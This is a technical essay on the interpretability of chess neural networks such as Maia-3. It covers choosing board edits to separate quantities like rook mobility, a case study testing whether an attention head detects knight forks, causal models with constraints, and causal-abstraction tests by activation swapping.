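| f1, a1, e1 | 49 |
| h1, a4, e1 | 196 |

The last set scores best because it changes mobility the most. The rook has 14 moves on a4 and none on h1, where its own king and pawn block it. But a network may well treat a rook that can't move as a special case, so a weight estimated from that board might be useless for ordinary rooks. The criterion favours extreme edits because it assumes the weighted sum is correct. As NIST's *Process Improvement* puts it, a design is "'optimal' only for that model". It would be sensible to exclude extreme boards from the list, or to include some moderate edits to check whether the effect of mobility is proportional.

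The same method can repair a study already under way. NIST suggests keeping the runs that worked and having the computer choose either replacements for the impossible ones or additional runs that separate aliased effects. For a researcher who began with a1 and e1, the move to f1 is one such additional run.

### Choosing edits before seeing the responses

The change vectors depend only on the boards and the rules, so a researcher can compute them, look for aliasing and compare possible designs before running the network. Settling on the edits at that stage also prevents bias, because someone who keeps adding edits until the weights look sensible, or drops the ones with strange responses, can make almost any list of quantities appear to work. A researcher should drop an edit only for a reason visible on the board, such as a check to the king that the list of quantities leaves out.

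The set should contain more edits than weights, because only the extra edits can test the model. A researcher could fit the weights on f1, a1 and e1, then record the predicted rise of 0.2 for d3 before running the network on that board. One correct prediction would not prove much, but dozens would be strong evidence for the additive model. If the predictions fail in a consistent pattern, that pattern often helps identify the quantity the model left out.

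The held-out edits also need to be different enough from those used for fitting. Tang and colleagues at first split their data at random by piece, which put many of the same positions into both the training and the test data. They later assigned each whole game to either training or test, but 6–8% of the test positions still appeared in training because many games share an opening. It is best to hold out whole positions and at least one whole kind of edit. If every fitted edit moves the rook, for example, a good test is to leave the rook where it is and restrict its mobility with a pawn.

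## What did further edits do to the claim of a fork detector in Maia-3?

Experiments on the chess network Maia-3 in 2026 combined matched controls, a 2×2 design and ablation. Together, these methods supported the claim that one attention head detects forks, but the claim failed when a pawn made the fork instead of a knight.

A *fork* is a move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. In *Fork around and find out*, Litman (2026) chose what seemed the cleanest kind, a knight move that attacks the enemy king and queen. The opponent has to answer the check, and the knight then takes the queen. Litman wanted to know how deep in the network such a move first gets a high score.

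### Reading a move's score layer by layer

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes three main sizes of Maia-3. Litman used the smallest, which has 5 million parameters and correctly predicts the human's move 55.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the largest. It has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with eight attention heads in each. Each head sets the attention weight between any two squares by adding two terms, one that compares the squares' contents and one that depends mainly on where they are on the board.

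An edited board without a history should cause less trouble in Maia-3 than in Leela. Maia-3 also takes the seven previous positions as input, but when earlier positions are missing, the input repeats the earliest one available. Monroe and colleagues hid some of the history in 5% of training examples to train the model on such inputs.

Litman used the *logit lens* to follow a move's score through the network. This technique passes the internal state at an intermediate point straight to the output layer, as if the network ended there. Litman read the scores at 18 points: at the input, after each of the two steps in every layer, and at the end. The test set was 500 forks that players had made in games on Lichess. In each one, the knight's move captured nothing, and the opponent could not capture the knight in reply. Litman set the player rating to 2700.

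For each fork, Litman recorded the first point at which its logit passed 2.5, a threshold Litman calls somewhat arbitrary. In 92% of the positions, this was just after the attention step of layer 5. The location makes sense because a fork depends on several squares, and only attention moves information between squares.

Head 5 in that layer stood out. In Litman's running example, a black knight moves from e4 to f2, where it attacks White's king on h1 and queen on d3. In head 5, e4 gave 23.8% of its attention to f2, about 15 times an equal share among the 64 squares. From f2, the location term favoured d3 and h1 much more than the contents term did (3.0 and 3.4, against 0.6 and 1.4). So the head's attention seemed to follow the knight's moves largely because of where the squares are.

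This pattern fits a fork detector, but it also fits a head that handles knight moves in general. Jenner and colleagues had already found that attention follows knight moves in 22 of Leela's 360 heads. Litman called the choice between these two explanations the most important open question about the first result.

The logit lens itself also warrants caution. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted it to Leela in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found "forgotten" solutions of the kind described earlier, and they also found that the ranking of moves kept changing until the last few layers. Passing a threshold at layer 5 shows that the score is readable there, but not that the network has finished computing it.

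### Taking away one threat at a time

A fork of king and queen is usually the best move, so layer 5 might be where good moves of any kind get their scores. Litman therefore checked the second-best move in each position. Only 18% of these moves first passed the threshold at layer 5.

The fixed threshold weakens that control. A second-best move usually ends with a lower score, so it tends to pass the threshold later, even if its score rises at the same layer. Litman avoided this problem in the later paper on skill levels by setting the threshold at 75% of each move's own final score.

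The next controls kept the knight's move and changed what it attacked. Deleting the queen left only the check, and relocating the king left only the attack on the queen. With a fourth group in which the move made neither threat, they form a 2×2 design. The figures are the shares of positions in which the move first passed the threshold at layer 5:

| | Move attacks the queen | Move does not attack the queen |
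|---|---|---|
| **Move gives check** | 92% | about 70% |
| **Move does not give check** | 32% | 6% |

Both threats contribute to the effect, but the check contributes more. Litman had expected the effect to disappear without the queen, and tentatively concluded that layer 5 is where the network resolves *forcing* moves, which require an immediate reply.

Deleting the opponent's queen also puts the side to move a queen ahead, which changes the value of its other moves. It also removes the queen's attacks and defences, which can turn a harmless check into a dangerous one. The check was still the network's top move in 172 of the 500 edited positions, or 34%.

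Litman used that figure to argue against the idea that layer 5 is only where top moves become readable, since 70% is far more than 34%. The argument holds up even with some allowance for other moves. Suppose that top moves pass at layer 5 as often as the original forks did (92%) and the rest as often as second-best moves did (18%). The expected share would be

0.34 × 92% + 0.66 × 18% ≈ 43%

which is still well below 70%.

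In the running example, the knight's move to f2 is checkmate with or without White's queen on the board. It is hardly a fork in the usual sense, because the game ends before Black can take the queen. Litman suggests that leaving out forks that give mate might improve the selection.

### Where the king can go

For the edit that moves the king, Litman set three conditions:

- The new position must be legal.
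- The king must not defend the square where the knight lands, because it could then capture the knight.
- The knight's move must not give check, either directly or by uncovering an attack from another piece.

In the running example, the nearest square to h1 that meets these conditions is h4. On g1 the king would be in check from Black's bishop on h2, on f1 it would defend f2, and on h3 or g4 the knight would still give check. Moving the king to h4 removes the knight's check as intended, but it also removes the mate and exposes the king. Black can now check it by moving the queen to e7 or d8, or by pushing a pawn to g5, and none of these moves gave check before.

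In later experiments, Litman chose the nearest safe square, which limits the disturbance, but in a position like this one, even that square is three steps away.

### Do the two threats add up?

The four groups allowed Litman to ask whether the network treats a fork as something more than a check plus an attack on the queen. In the discussion of *Watch a chess transformer think*, Litman had described a simpler test: remove one forked piece at a time and compare the fork's score with the sum of the scores for the two single threats. That sum counts whatever else the knight's move is worth twice. The 2×2 design corrects this by using the fourth group:

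I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

On the logit scale, this interaction stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end. Litman concludes that the network mostly builds the fork's score from its parts, but does not settle whether the final rise matters.

An extra 1.5 logits could matter quite a lot, because it multiplies a move's odds against any other move by about 4.5, and only the final scores determine what the network plays. The evidence for simple addition is therefore better for the middle of the network than for its output.

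The percentages give a similar answer. If they added, the share for the full fork would be

70 + 32 − 6 = 96

compared with the observed 92. Adding log odds instead, to allow for the ceiling at 100%, predicts about 94.5%. Either way, the fork passes the threshold at layer 5 about as often as its two parts would suggest. But the subtraction also assumes that deleting the queen has the same side effects wherever the king stands, which is doubtful when the king has moved from a corner into the open.

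The later paper seems to support the opposite conclusion, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Litman removed each head in turn and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered to a move, giving more weight to heads with larger effects. Raising the player rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average deeper by 0.86 layers for knight forks, 0.40 for checks alone and 0.34 for queen attacks alone. Litman notes that 0.86 is more than the other two combined, as one might expect if a fork is more than a check plus a queen attack. But average depths need not add up, even when the scores do.

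### Removing the head

The logit lens showed where the score appeared, but not which component produced it. Litman therefore removed the output of each head in layer 5, one at a time, on 100 forks. Without head 5, the fork was no longer the top move in 62 of them, compared with at most 11 for any other head. The fork's logit fell by 2.94 on average without head 5, and by no more than 0.14 when any other head was removed.

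A fall of 2.94 in the fork's score cuts its odds relative to another move by a factor of about 19, if the other move's score stays the same. This is strong evidence that the network relies on head 5 when it scores these moves. But all 100 moves were knight forks, so the test could not show whether the head was responding to the fork or to the knight.

### A knight made every move

The same limitation runs through the whole 2×2 design. Let C be 1 if the move gives check, Q be 1 if it attacks the queen, and K be 1 if the moving piece is a knight. Two quite different rules for what layer 5 adds to a move's score are

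s = αC + βQ

s = K(αC + βQ)

The first rule applies to checks and queen attacks by any piece, and the second only to those by knights. K is 1 in all four groups, so the two rules give the same predictions no matter how many positions of this kind Litman tested.

The fourth group does rule out the simplest alternative, that all knight moves get their scores at layer 5, because only 6% of those moves passed the threshold there. The second-best moves presumably included some by other pieces, but the 18% figure doesn't separate them. Sorting them by piece would have been an easy first test.

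No edit of the kind Litman used could have replaced the knight with another piece and kept the fork, because no other piece can attack any of a knight's target squares from the same place. A queen, rook, bishop, king or pawn on f2 would attack neither d3 nor h1. To get a fork by another piece, a researcher would have to move the king or queen as well, or find a different position.

Litman's early tests, reported alongside the 2×2 results, suggested that the network used head 5 for an ordinary strong knight move but not for a quiet knight move in the opening or a pawn fork. In a larger test on 250 pawn forks of king and queen, removing head 5 raised the logits of the forking moves slightly, by 0.10 on average. Removing heads one at a time across all layers on 300 pawn forks gave a very different pattern from the one for knights, with no single dominant head.

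The pawn positions were not matched to the knight positions and probably differ from them in several ways, such as the stage of the game and the distance between the king and queen. Those differences do not easily explain a gap as large as the one between −2.94 and +0.10, and a head that detected forks in general should have mattered in both sets of positions.

### Threats and pointless moves

After the fork explanation failed, Litman tested which knight moves the head affects. Litman collected "hollow" attacks, in which a knight attacks a defended or unimportant piece without creating a real threat, and removed head 5 on 400 moves for each type of target. A positive change means the head had been lowering the move's score.

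| Piece attacked to no purpose | Change in the move's logit without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Queen | +0.56 |
| Rook | +0.13 |
| Bishop | −0.01 |
| Pawn | −0.11 |

The head lowers the score of an empty attack on a queen and slightly raises that of an empty attack on a pawn. In one position where a knight gained time by attacking the queen, the change was −1.13, which means the head had raised the move's score. Litman took this to mean that the head responds to the value of the real threat.

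Another test classified knight moves as good or bad, and as attacking or *quiet* (creating no new attack). It excluded captures, promotions, checks and blunders. A good move was the network's first choice, while a bad move had a probability of at most 2% and ranked around tenth or lower.

| | Quiet | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| **Bad** | +0.78 | +0.27 |

The head suppressed bad quiet moves almost three times as much as bad attacking moves. Litman calls the bad quiet moves pointless, and the later paper describes the head's distinctive role as suppressing "aimless" knight moves.

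The table would look much the same if the head simply gave some support to good moves and, separately, some to attacking moves. Pointless moves would then come out worst because they are neither good nor attacking, without the head responding to pointlessness itself. Going from quiet to attacking lowers the change by 0.37 for good moves and by 0.51 for bad ones, and the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.10, so it may well be chance. Litman applied the same reasoning to the fork.

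### The cost of going back to collected positions

The pawn forks solved a problem that the edits could not, but using collected boards instead of edited ones brought back confounding. Good and bad knight moves come from different positions and differ in many ways besides their quality. For example, pointless moves may more often take a knight away from the centre. A knight attacks eight squares from the centre and only two from a corner, so a head that responds to mobility could produce part of the same pattern.

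Defining good moves by the network's final score also introduces a bias, because that score already includes head 5's contribution. The highest-scoring moves will tend to be ones where the head raised the score, and the lowest-scoring moves ones where it lowered the score. Even a head that added random amounts would therefore show some difference between good and bad moves. Grading the moves with a separate engine would remove this bias, and running the same comparison on other heads would show how large it is. The bias is a weaker explanation for the difference between quiet and attacking moves, because the moves within each row met the same standard.

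The hand-written selection rules also leave some doubt about what counts as a threat. The second test counted an attack as real if the target was undefended or worth more than the attacker. A knight's attack on a defended queen is therefore real, because a queen is worth more than a knight. But the hollow attacks were supposed to be on defended or worthless pieces, so the same attack could also count as hollow. The results for queens, where the pattern is strongest, depend on how the selection program handled such cases.

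Edits could also test whether head 5 responds to threats. One edit would start with a pointless knight move and add an undefended enemy rook on an empty square that the knight will attack after moving. The landing square and the knight's mobility would stay the same. A control edit would put the rook on a square the knight won't attack. If head 5 responds to threats, its effect on the move should change much more with the first edit than with the control.

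The result also may not hold beyond one small network at one high rating. In the 23-million-parameter version, Litman found that different heads contributed to forks. At a rating of 2500, one head in layer 5 and one in layer 7 accounted for about 30% of the total effect of all heads on knight forks. Their contributions were four to eight times as large as at 700. A head in layer 2 contributed between 0.5 and 0.75 logits to forks by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks alike, at every rating. So the larger network does seem to use some of the same machinery for different kinds of fork, although that head may only be responding to valuable pieces near each other.

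A network may have the relevant information even if a head does little at a low rating. In Maia-2, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final output layer and raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. Testing head 5 at 2700 therefore can't show how the same network scores knight moves when it imitates a beginner.

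## How do causal models represent quantities that the rules tie together?

A causal claim such as "the network values mobility" implies that changing the rook's mobility would change the output. Causal models are the standard mathematical tool for such claims, but in their ordinary form they let a researcher change mobility while leaving every piece where it is, which no edit to the position can do.

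### A model that allows impossible boards

A causal model consists of variables and equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others, such as the risk of a disease in terms of diet. To represent an *intervention*, you replace a variable's equation with a chosen value and work out the other variables from the remaining equations. In an ordinary model you can do this to any variable, and to several at once. This requires that each variable can take any of its values, whatever values the others have, a condition the philosopher James Woodward calls *independent fixability*.

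Mobility does not meet this requirement. In the rook position, White's rook on d1 has 9 moves and Black's bishop is on d5. An ordinary model with variables for the two pieces' squares and the rook's mobility would let a researcher keep both squares and set mobility to 12. No such board exists, so the network can't be run on it and no experiment can test the model's prediction. Leaving mobility out would fix this, but then the model couldn't express the hypothesis.

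Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, describe the same difficulty with blood cholesterol. If total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, then it is a contradiction for LDL to be 120, HDL to be 70 and the total to be 180, but an ordinary model allows it.

### Two ways to reach a medium total

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments that assigned patients to different diets to test whether total cholesterol affects heart disease. Some found that a higher total raised the risk, and others found that it lowered the risk. LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease and HDL cholesterol protects against it, so the effect of a diet depended on which type it raised.

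Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, analyze a simplified version with invented probabilities:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

Setting the total to medium gives a risk of either 10% or 80%, depending on how it is set, compared with about 48% in their population as a whole. This is an *ambiguous intervention*, an instruction to set a quantity when there are several ways to do so, with different consequences. Observing the population doesn't show which risk would result. By their figures, people who already have a medium total have a risk of 61%, because most of them have high LDL.

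Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to answer what a medium total does. A researcher could report the whole range, average over the possible methods weighted by how likely each one is, or answer "can't tell". Reporting the result of only one method would be misleading, but a randomized trial of a single diet does that, and its results wouldn't show that the choice of diet mattered. Similarly, a study that raises mobility only by moving rooks can't show whether the method matters.

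In a second version of the example, the risk depends only on the total: 10% when it is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high. Both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk, so Spirtes and Scheines call the effect *determinate*. An effect can be determinate for one outcome but not for another. In their example, high HDL also causes a different disease, whose risk still depends on how someone reached the medium total.

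### Equations, allowed states and disconnection

The models that Beckers and colleagues propose have a third part in addition to variables and equations: a set of allowed states. The equations represent causes, and the allowed states represent everything that holds by definition or arithmetic. In their fuller cholesterol model, diet determines HDL, LDL and a third type, VLDL, and these affect the arteries. The total has no equation of its own. The allowed states are those in which

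TOTAL = HDL + LDL + VLDL

A patient with an HDL of 50, an LDL of 120 and a VLDL of 30 has a total cholesterol of 200. Setting LDL to 140 raises the total to 220. But setting the total to 220 directly creates a contradiction, because the equations still give the three types values that add up to 200.

When no allowed state fits an instruction, every claim about its effect is true by default, since no state can contradict it. In one of the team's examples, the temperature is 35 °C, and a patient will get heatstroke if it reaches 40 °C. If a researcher sets the temperature to 104 °F while an equation still holds it at 35 °C, the model has no solution. The claim "The patient will not get heatstroke" then counts as true, even though 104 °F equals 40 °C. So a researcher has to check that a solution exists before drawing any conclusion.

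To avoid such contradictions, the team add an operation that *disconnects* a variable. It deletes the variable's equation without choosing a new value, so that only the constraints limit it. For the patient above, the instruction

disc(LDL), TOTAL ← 220

keeps HDL and VLDL as they were and raises LDL to 140, which is bad for the arteries. Disconnecting HDL instead raises HDL to 70, which is good for them. Disconnecting all three allows any combination that adds up to 220, and the instruction is ambiguous again.

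The quantities held fixed can be derived ones. In another of the team's examples, a point has horizontal and vertical coordinates X and Y, and a distance and an angle from the origin. Suppose it starts at (3, 4), at a distance of 5, and the instruction is to set X to 4. Keeping Y fixed moves the point to (4, 4), keeping the angle fixed moves it outward to (4, 5.33), and keeping the distance fixed rotates it to (4, 3).

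### Setting the rook's mobility to 12

The same method works for the rook position. The researcher gives every variable an equation that keeps it at its original value, whether it is a base fact, such as the rook's file, or a derived quantity, such as whether White can mate in one. The allowed states are the legal boards, with every derived quantity calculated correctly. To change the position, the researcher chooses which variables to disconnect.

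Moving the rook to e1 or a1, or removing the bishop, gives the rook 12 moves. White then has mate in one if the rook is on e1 or the bishop is gone, but not if the rook is on a1, because the bishop can capture on a8. The table shows which boards satisfy "set the rook's mobility to 12" under different choices. Every row also disconnects the derived quantities other than mate in one, so those can change freely.

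| Base fact that may change | May mate in one change? | Boards that fit | Mate in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook's file and row | yes | Rook on a1, b1, c1, e1, a7, b7, c7 or e7 | yes, except from a1 and a7 |
| Rook's file | yes | Rook on a1, b1, c1 or e1 | yes, except from a1 |
| Rook's file | no | Rook on a1 | no |
| Rook's row | yes | none | – |
| Whether the bishop is on the board | yes | Bishop removed | yes |

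Three of the choices leave one board or none, so the instruction is no longer ambiguous. The researcher could also choose the e1 board by naming the square, but then mobility would no longer be part of the instruction.

The disconnected variables are the permitted side effects. The researcher gets an isolating pair by disconnecting only base facts, setting the target concept to a new value and leaving every rival quantity connected. For example, moving Black's pawn from f7 to e6 ended the attack on an undefended bishop without changing any of the six listed rivals. If such an instruction has no solution, no isolating pair exists for that list of rivals, and the researcher has to drop a rival or choose a different starting position.

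The model also clarifies the scope of a claim. By the team's definitions, a claim about an instruction's effect must hold on every board that fits the instruction. The three-edit example used invented weights of 2 for the attack, 0.1 for each rook move and 5 for the mate. With those weights, among the four boards on the first row, the value falls by 1.7 with the rook on a1 and rises by 3.3 on each of the others. The claim "setting mobility to 12 raises the value" is therefore false, although "setting mobility to 12 can raise the value" is true. The average change is a rise of 2.05, which none of the four edits produces.

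### Which quantities can edits separate?

Two quantities that are aliased in one study may still be separable with other edits. When the rook moves from d1 to a1 or e1, its mobility and White's total number of legal moves both rise by 3. But the total also includes 2 king moves and 6 pawn moves, and adding a black pawn on h3 lowers the total by 1 without affecting the rook. Whether any edit can separate two quantities depends on the rules:

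| Relation | Example | What edits can show |
|---|---|---|
| Some edits separate the quantities | The rook's mobility and mate in one, on the boards with the rook on a1 and e1 | The effect of each quantity |
| Edits separate them only in some positions | The rook's attack on a piece and the legal capture of that piece | The effect of each quantity in those positions |
| An exact identity links them | Total threats, defined as White's threats minus Black's | Only combinations of their effects |

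Pinning the rook, for instance, can make its capture of a piece illegal while leaving its attack on that piece in place. But applying the result to rooks that are free to move assumes that a pin doesn't change how the network treats an attack. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) illustrates similar limits on changing one quantity alone, using a point confined to an ellipse. In the middle, one can change either coordinate alone, but near the edge a large enough change in one forces a change in the other.

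With an exact identity, there is no such region. Stockfish 8, whose terms McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero, scores White's threats W and Black's threats B and defines total threats as W − B. Suppose a researcher includes all three in a weighted sum:

w₁W + w₂B + w₃(W − B) = (w₁ + w₃)W + (w₂ − w₃)B

Edits can determine only the two weights in brackets on the right. If the value rises by 0.4 for each unit of White's threats and falls by 0.4 for each unit of Black's, the three individual weights could be 0.4, −0.4 and 0, or 0, 0 and 0.4, or 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2. All these sets give the same value on every legal board, so no further edit can distinguish them.

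Edits can still test whether the total is all that matters. If an edit raises White's and Black's threats by the same amount, the total stays the same, so a network that responds only to the total should give the same output. If White's threats add 0.4 to the output and Black's subtract only 0.1, the total can't be the whole explanation. This is a test of determinacy, the question from the cholesterol example of whether different ways of reaching the same total have the same effect.

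Total threats are White's threats minus Black's, so if one linear probe predicts White's threats from a layer's activations and another predicts Black's, subtracting the second from the first gives a linear probe for the total. The success of this combined probe is no further evidence that the network computes the difference.

When an identity links several quantities, it makes sense to drop one and state the hypothesis using the others. Woodward (2016), in *The problem of variable choice*, argues more generally that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis. W and B are a reasonable choice for threats because they allow the network to weigh the two sides differently.

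### Can mobility cause anything at all?

Some philosophers would object to the question itself. In Woodward's 2003 theory, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while the relevant other variables stay fixed. The intervention must also be independent of any cause of Y that does not act through X. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that no quantity fixed by others can meet these conditions. His example is a mental state that depends on a brain state, but the argument also applies to mobility:

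1. If mobility causes the network's output, it must be possible to change mobility independently of every cause of the output that does not act through mobility.
2. The placement of the pieces causes the output.
3. Placement does not act through mobility, because the link between them is a calculation and not a causal process.
4. Any change in mobility requires a change in placement.
5. So mobility does not cause the output.

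The argument would rule out every derived quantity in every network, whatever the experiments found. Baumgartner does not accept the corresponding conclusion about mental states. He thinks science should decide whether mental states have physical effects, and that the argument counts against one of its own premises.

Shapiro and Sober, whose paper Baumgartner was answering, say that researchers should control for common causes of X and Y but should not hold fixed the underlying state that X depends on, since X cannot change unless that state changes. Baumgartner replies that this abandons Woodward's definitions. One could weaken the definitions so that they apply only where the required interventions are possible, but then they would not apply to mobility. Woodward suggested in 2008 that causal claims are ill-defined if they need impossible interventions, but Baumgartner points out that such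 claims are false under Woodward's 2003 definitions.

Woodward later changed the account. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that the objection rests on mistakes about what to hold fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable simultaneously changes the underlying state, which is not a confounder. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, accepts that revised theories can avoid the contradiction, but asks whether they allow experiments to show that higher-level causes exist. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop what they consider the strongest version of the objection and propose a new way to overcome it.

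Woodward's revision seems right for experiments on games, as far as it goes. It would be absurd to dismiss a result about mobility because the pieces also moved. But the exemption covers only the placement that produces the mobility. A mate on e8 is another consequence of the same placement, and the rook can have 12 moves without that mate, so the mate remains a confound that the researcher has to control. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) explains relations between levels through fat-handed interventions, the term that Atrey and colleagues applied to edits in Atari games. On that view, one edit changes both the placement and the mobility, and neither change causes the other.

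### Starting from the available edits

Janzing and Garrido Mejia define causation using a list of *elementary actions*, the basic things someone can do to a system, so they don't require a perfectly targeted intervention. X counts as a cause of Y if every action on the list either changes X but preserves the relation between X and Y, or changes the relation but leaves X alone.

One of their examples is an urn of red and blue balls. The player may swap a ball of one color for a ball of the other, or add or remove a red ball. Swaps change the number of blue balls but not the total, while adding or removing a red ball changes the total but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the number of red balls would cause the number of blue ones.

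Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this is a strange thing for causation to depend on, but they think it is unavoidable for some quantities. For instance, the hours someone spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24. Nobody can measure the effect on health of an extra hour of work alone, because that hour has to come from something else. But researchers can measure the effect of swapping one particular activity for another, much as they can measure the effect of a particular swap in a maze that has a fixed number of connections.

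In chess, the definition often gives no answer. Moving the rook from d1 to a1 keeps White's total number of legal moves 8 higher than the rook's mobility, so it preserves the relation between them, and adding the pawn on h3 changes only that relation. If those were the only edits, mobility would count as a cause of the total. But moving the rook to f1 takes a square from White's king, so mobility falls to 5, the total falls to 12 and the difference becomes 7. That edit changes both mobility and the relation, so it fits neither category. The proposal's list of permitted edits is more useful than its definition, because listing them, as Jenner and colleagues did for their search, makes clear which ways of changing a quantity a study's results cover.

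The earlier advice to choose edits before seeing the responses also applies to deciding what counts as a mobility edit. In a dialogue from *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025), Sofia believes that A causes B and asks Omar to intervene on B. Whenever his results contradict her prediction, she tells him that he must have changed something else as well, and she accepts his intervention only when the data match. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, no experiment can refute a model that fits the ordinary data. They also show that four requirements for what counts as an intervention, each reasonable alone, together lead to this rule. A chess researcher would make Sofia's mistake by rejecting every edit that fails to raise the value as "not really a change in mobility".

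Another option is to define interventions only for the treatment under study and use the other variables as measurements. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, a paper mainly about detecting unmeasured confounding. They observe that variables in real data often have no well-defined interventions, so assuming that every variable has one is "hard to defend in many applications". They add that everything might be manipulable at some finer level of detail, but that researchers can't wait for an infinitely precise microscope. In chess that finer level is already available, because an experimenter can set every square. A researcher could define interventions only on the pieces and measure mobility afterwards.

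### Is the effect of mobility a bad question?

This last option suggests that researchers should stop asking about the effect of mobility alone. Each edit has a definite effect on the output, and once the researcher has specified the whole board, mobility adds no information. Researchers who look for a single effect of mobility risk repeating the diet trials' mistake of treating each diet's result as the effect of total cholesterol.

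But a claim about mobility predicts what the network will do on a new board, which a list of edits and responses doesn't. It implies that different edits should have the same effect if they raise mobility by the same amount and match on the other quantities that matter. The question is reasonable if that prediction holds, which researchers can test.

The rook position allows a simple test. The boards with the rook on a1 and a7 match on every quantity in the earlier table: 12 rook moves, 20 legal moves, no attack on the bishop, no mate in one, a possible check, the same material and a file without pawns. A network that responds only to these quantities should give both boards the same value. If it gives the a7 board a higher value, it also responds to something that isn't in the table, perhaps the rook's attack on the f7 pawn. The researcher can then add that quantity, compare boards that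 also match on it and check whether the remaining differences shrink. If they don't, the researcher should report a range of effects, as Spirtes and Scheines recommend when nothing more is known.

The test also has to specify an output. The effect on the value could be nearly determinate, but the effect on the full policy can't be, because a rook on a1 and a rook on a7 have different legal moves. The network has to distribute its probabilities over different moves even if it assigns both positions the same value.

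## What does causal abstraction require of a set of edits?

Comparing a network's outputs on different boards can show that the output varies with a quantity such as mobility, but not where the network computes that quantity or whether it computes it as a separate step. *Causal abstraction* is a theory for testing claims about such steps. The researcher proposes a *high-level model*, a small causal model in human terms, and a mapping that assigns each of the model's variables to a part of the network. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the model always has the same effect on the output as the matching change inside the network.

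### Swapping one partial result

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum S at some location L, and then adds z. They test this with an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching plus a prediction of the output. The network runs on the *base* input, and the *source* input supplies the replacement activations at L.

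With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the network should now add 4 + 5 from the source to 3 from the base and output 12. The high-level model H is an abstraction of the network N if

H[S ← a′](a) = N[L ← a′](a)

for every base a and every source a′, and if a similar test succeeds for the location that holds z.

A single match proves little. If L actually held y + z, the swap would give 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. A source of (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses, because the original hypothesis predicts 12 and this one predicts 15. The method avoids being misled by such coincidences because it requires a match on all pairs. If all three numbers are digits from 0 to 9, the two hypotheses predict different outputs for 93.3% of the possible pairs, so a few random pairs would usually be enough to separate them. This works because the digits can vary independently. When the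 rules of a game tie two quantities together, random pairs may separate them rarely or never.

### One swap in the rook position

In the rook position, White's rook on d1 attacks Black's undefended bishop on d5, and White is 2 points ahead in material. Suppose a researcher proposes that the network's value follows the *attack model*

V = M + 2A

where M is the material balance and A is 1 if the rook attacks an undefended bishop and 0 otherwise. (The weights here are invented.) The researcher also proposes that the network holds A at location L. The base is the original position. The source has the rook on f1, where it doesn't attack the bishop, and lacks Black's pawn on h7, so White is 3 points ahead. The test has four steps:

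1. Run the network on the base. The model predicts 2 + 2 = 4.
2. Run it on the source and save the activations at L. For this board the model predicts 3 + 0 = 3.
3. Run it on the base again, overwriting L with the saved activations. The rest of the network still works from the base board.
4. Compare the output with the model's prediction, which takes M from the base and A from the source: 2 + 0 = 2.

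The missing pawn makes the test stricter because the predicted value differs from the values of both boards. Without that difference in material, the source board's value would also be 2, and the network would pass even if L held everything about the board.

### A rival model that always agrees

Another researcher proposes a *mobility model* instead, in which L holds the rook's mobility R:

V = M + (R − 5) / 2

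The rook has 9 moves on d1 and 5 on f1, so this model also adds 2 points when the rook is on d1 and none when it is on f1. It predicts 4 for the base, 3 for the source and 2 after the swap, the same as the attack model.

Suppose the researchers build 1,000 boards, half with the rook on d1 and half with it on f1, and vary the pawns in ways that change the material but not the attack or the rook's mobility. These boards give a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network matches the attack model on all of them, it also matches the mobility model on all of them. The matches are evidence against some other hypotheses, such as that L has no effect on the value, but they can't favour either model over the other because both make the observed results equally likely.

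This happens because R = 5 + 4A on every one of these boards. Attack and mobility are therefore aliased, and each model is a relabelled version of the other. Choosing a different location or testing more boards of the same kind would not separate them.

### Sources that separate the rivals

The researchers need sources for which the models predict different outputs. The table uses the original position as the base throughout and leaves material unchanged, apart from its share in the value. It also adds a third hypothesis, that L holds only the rook's square and the network later computes the attack from that square and the rest of the board.

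| Source board | Attack | Rook's mobility | Prediction if L holds the attack | Prediction if L holds mobility | Prediction if L holds the rook's square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook on f1 | no | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rook on a1 | no | 12 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Rook on d3 | yes | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Rook on d1, Black's pawn moved from f7 to e6 | no | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Moving the rook to a1 or d3 separates attack from mobility. But no source that only moves the rook can separate the attack from the rook's square, because the bishop is undefended in the base and in all those sources. The last source can, because it keeps the rook on d1 and ends the attack by defending the bishop. If L holds only the rook's square, the swap changes nothing.

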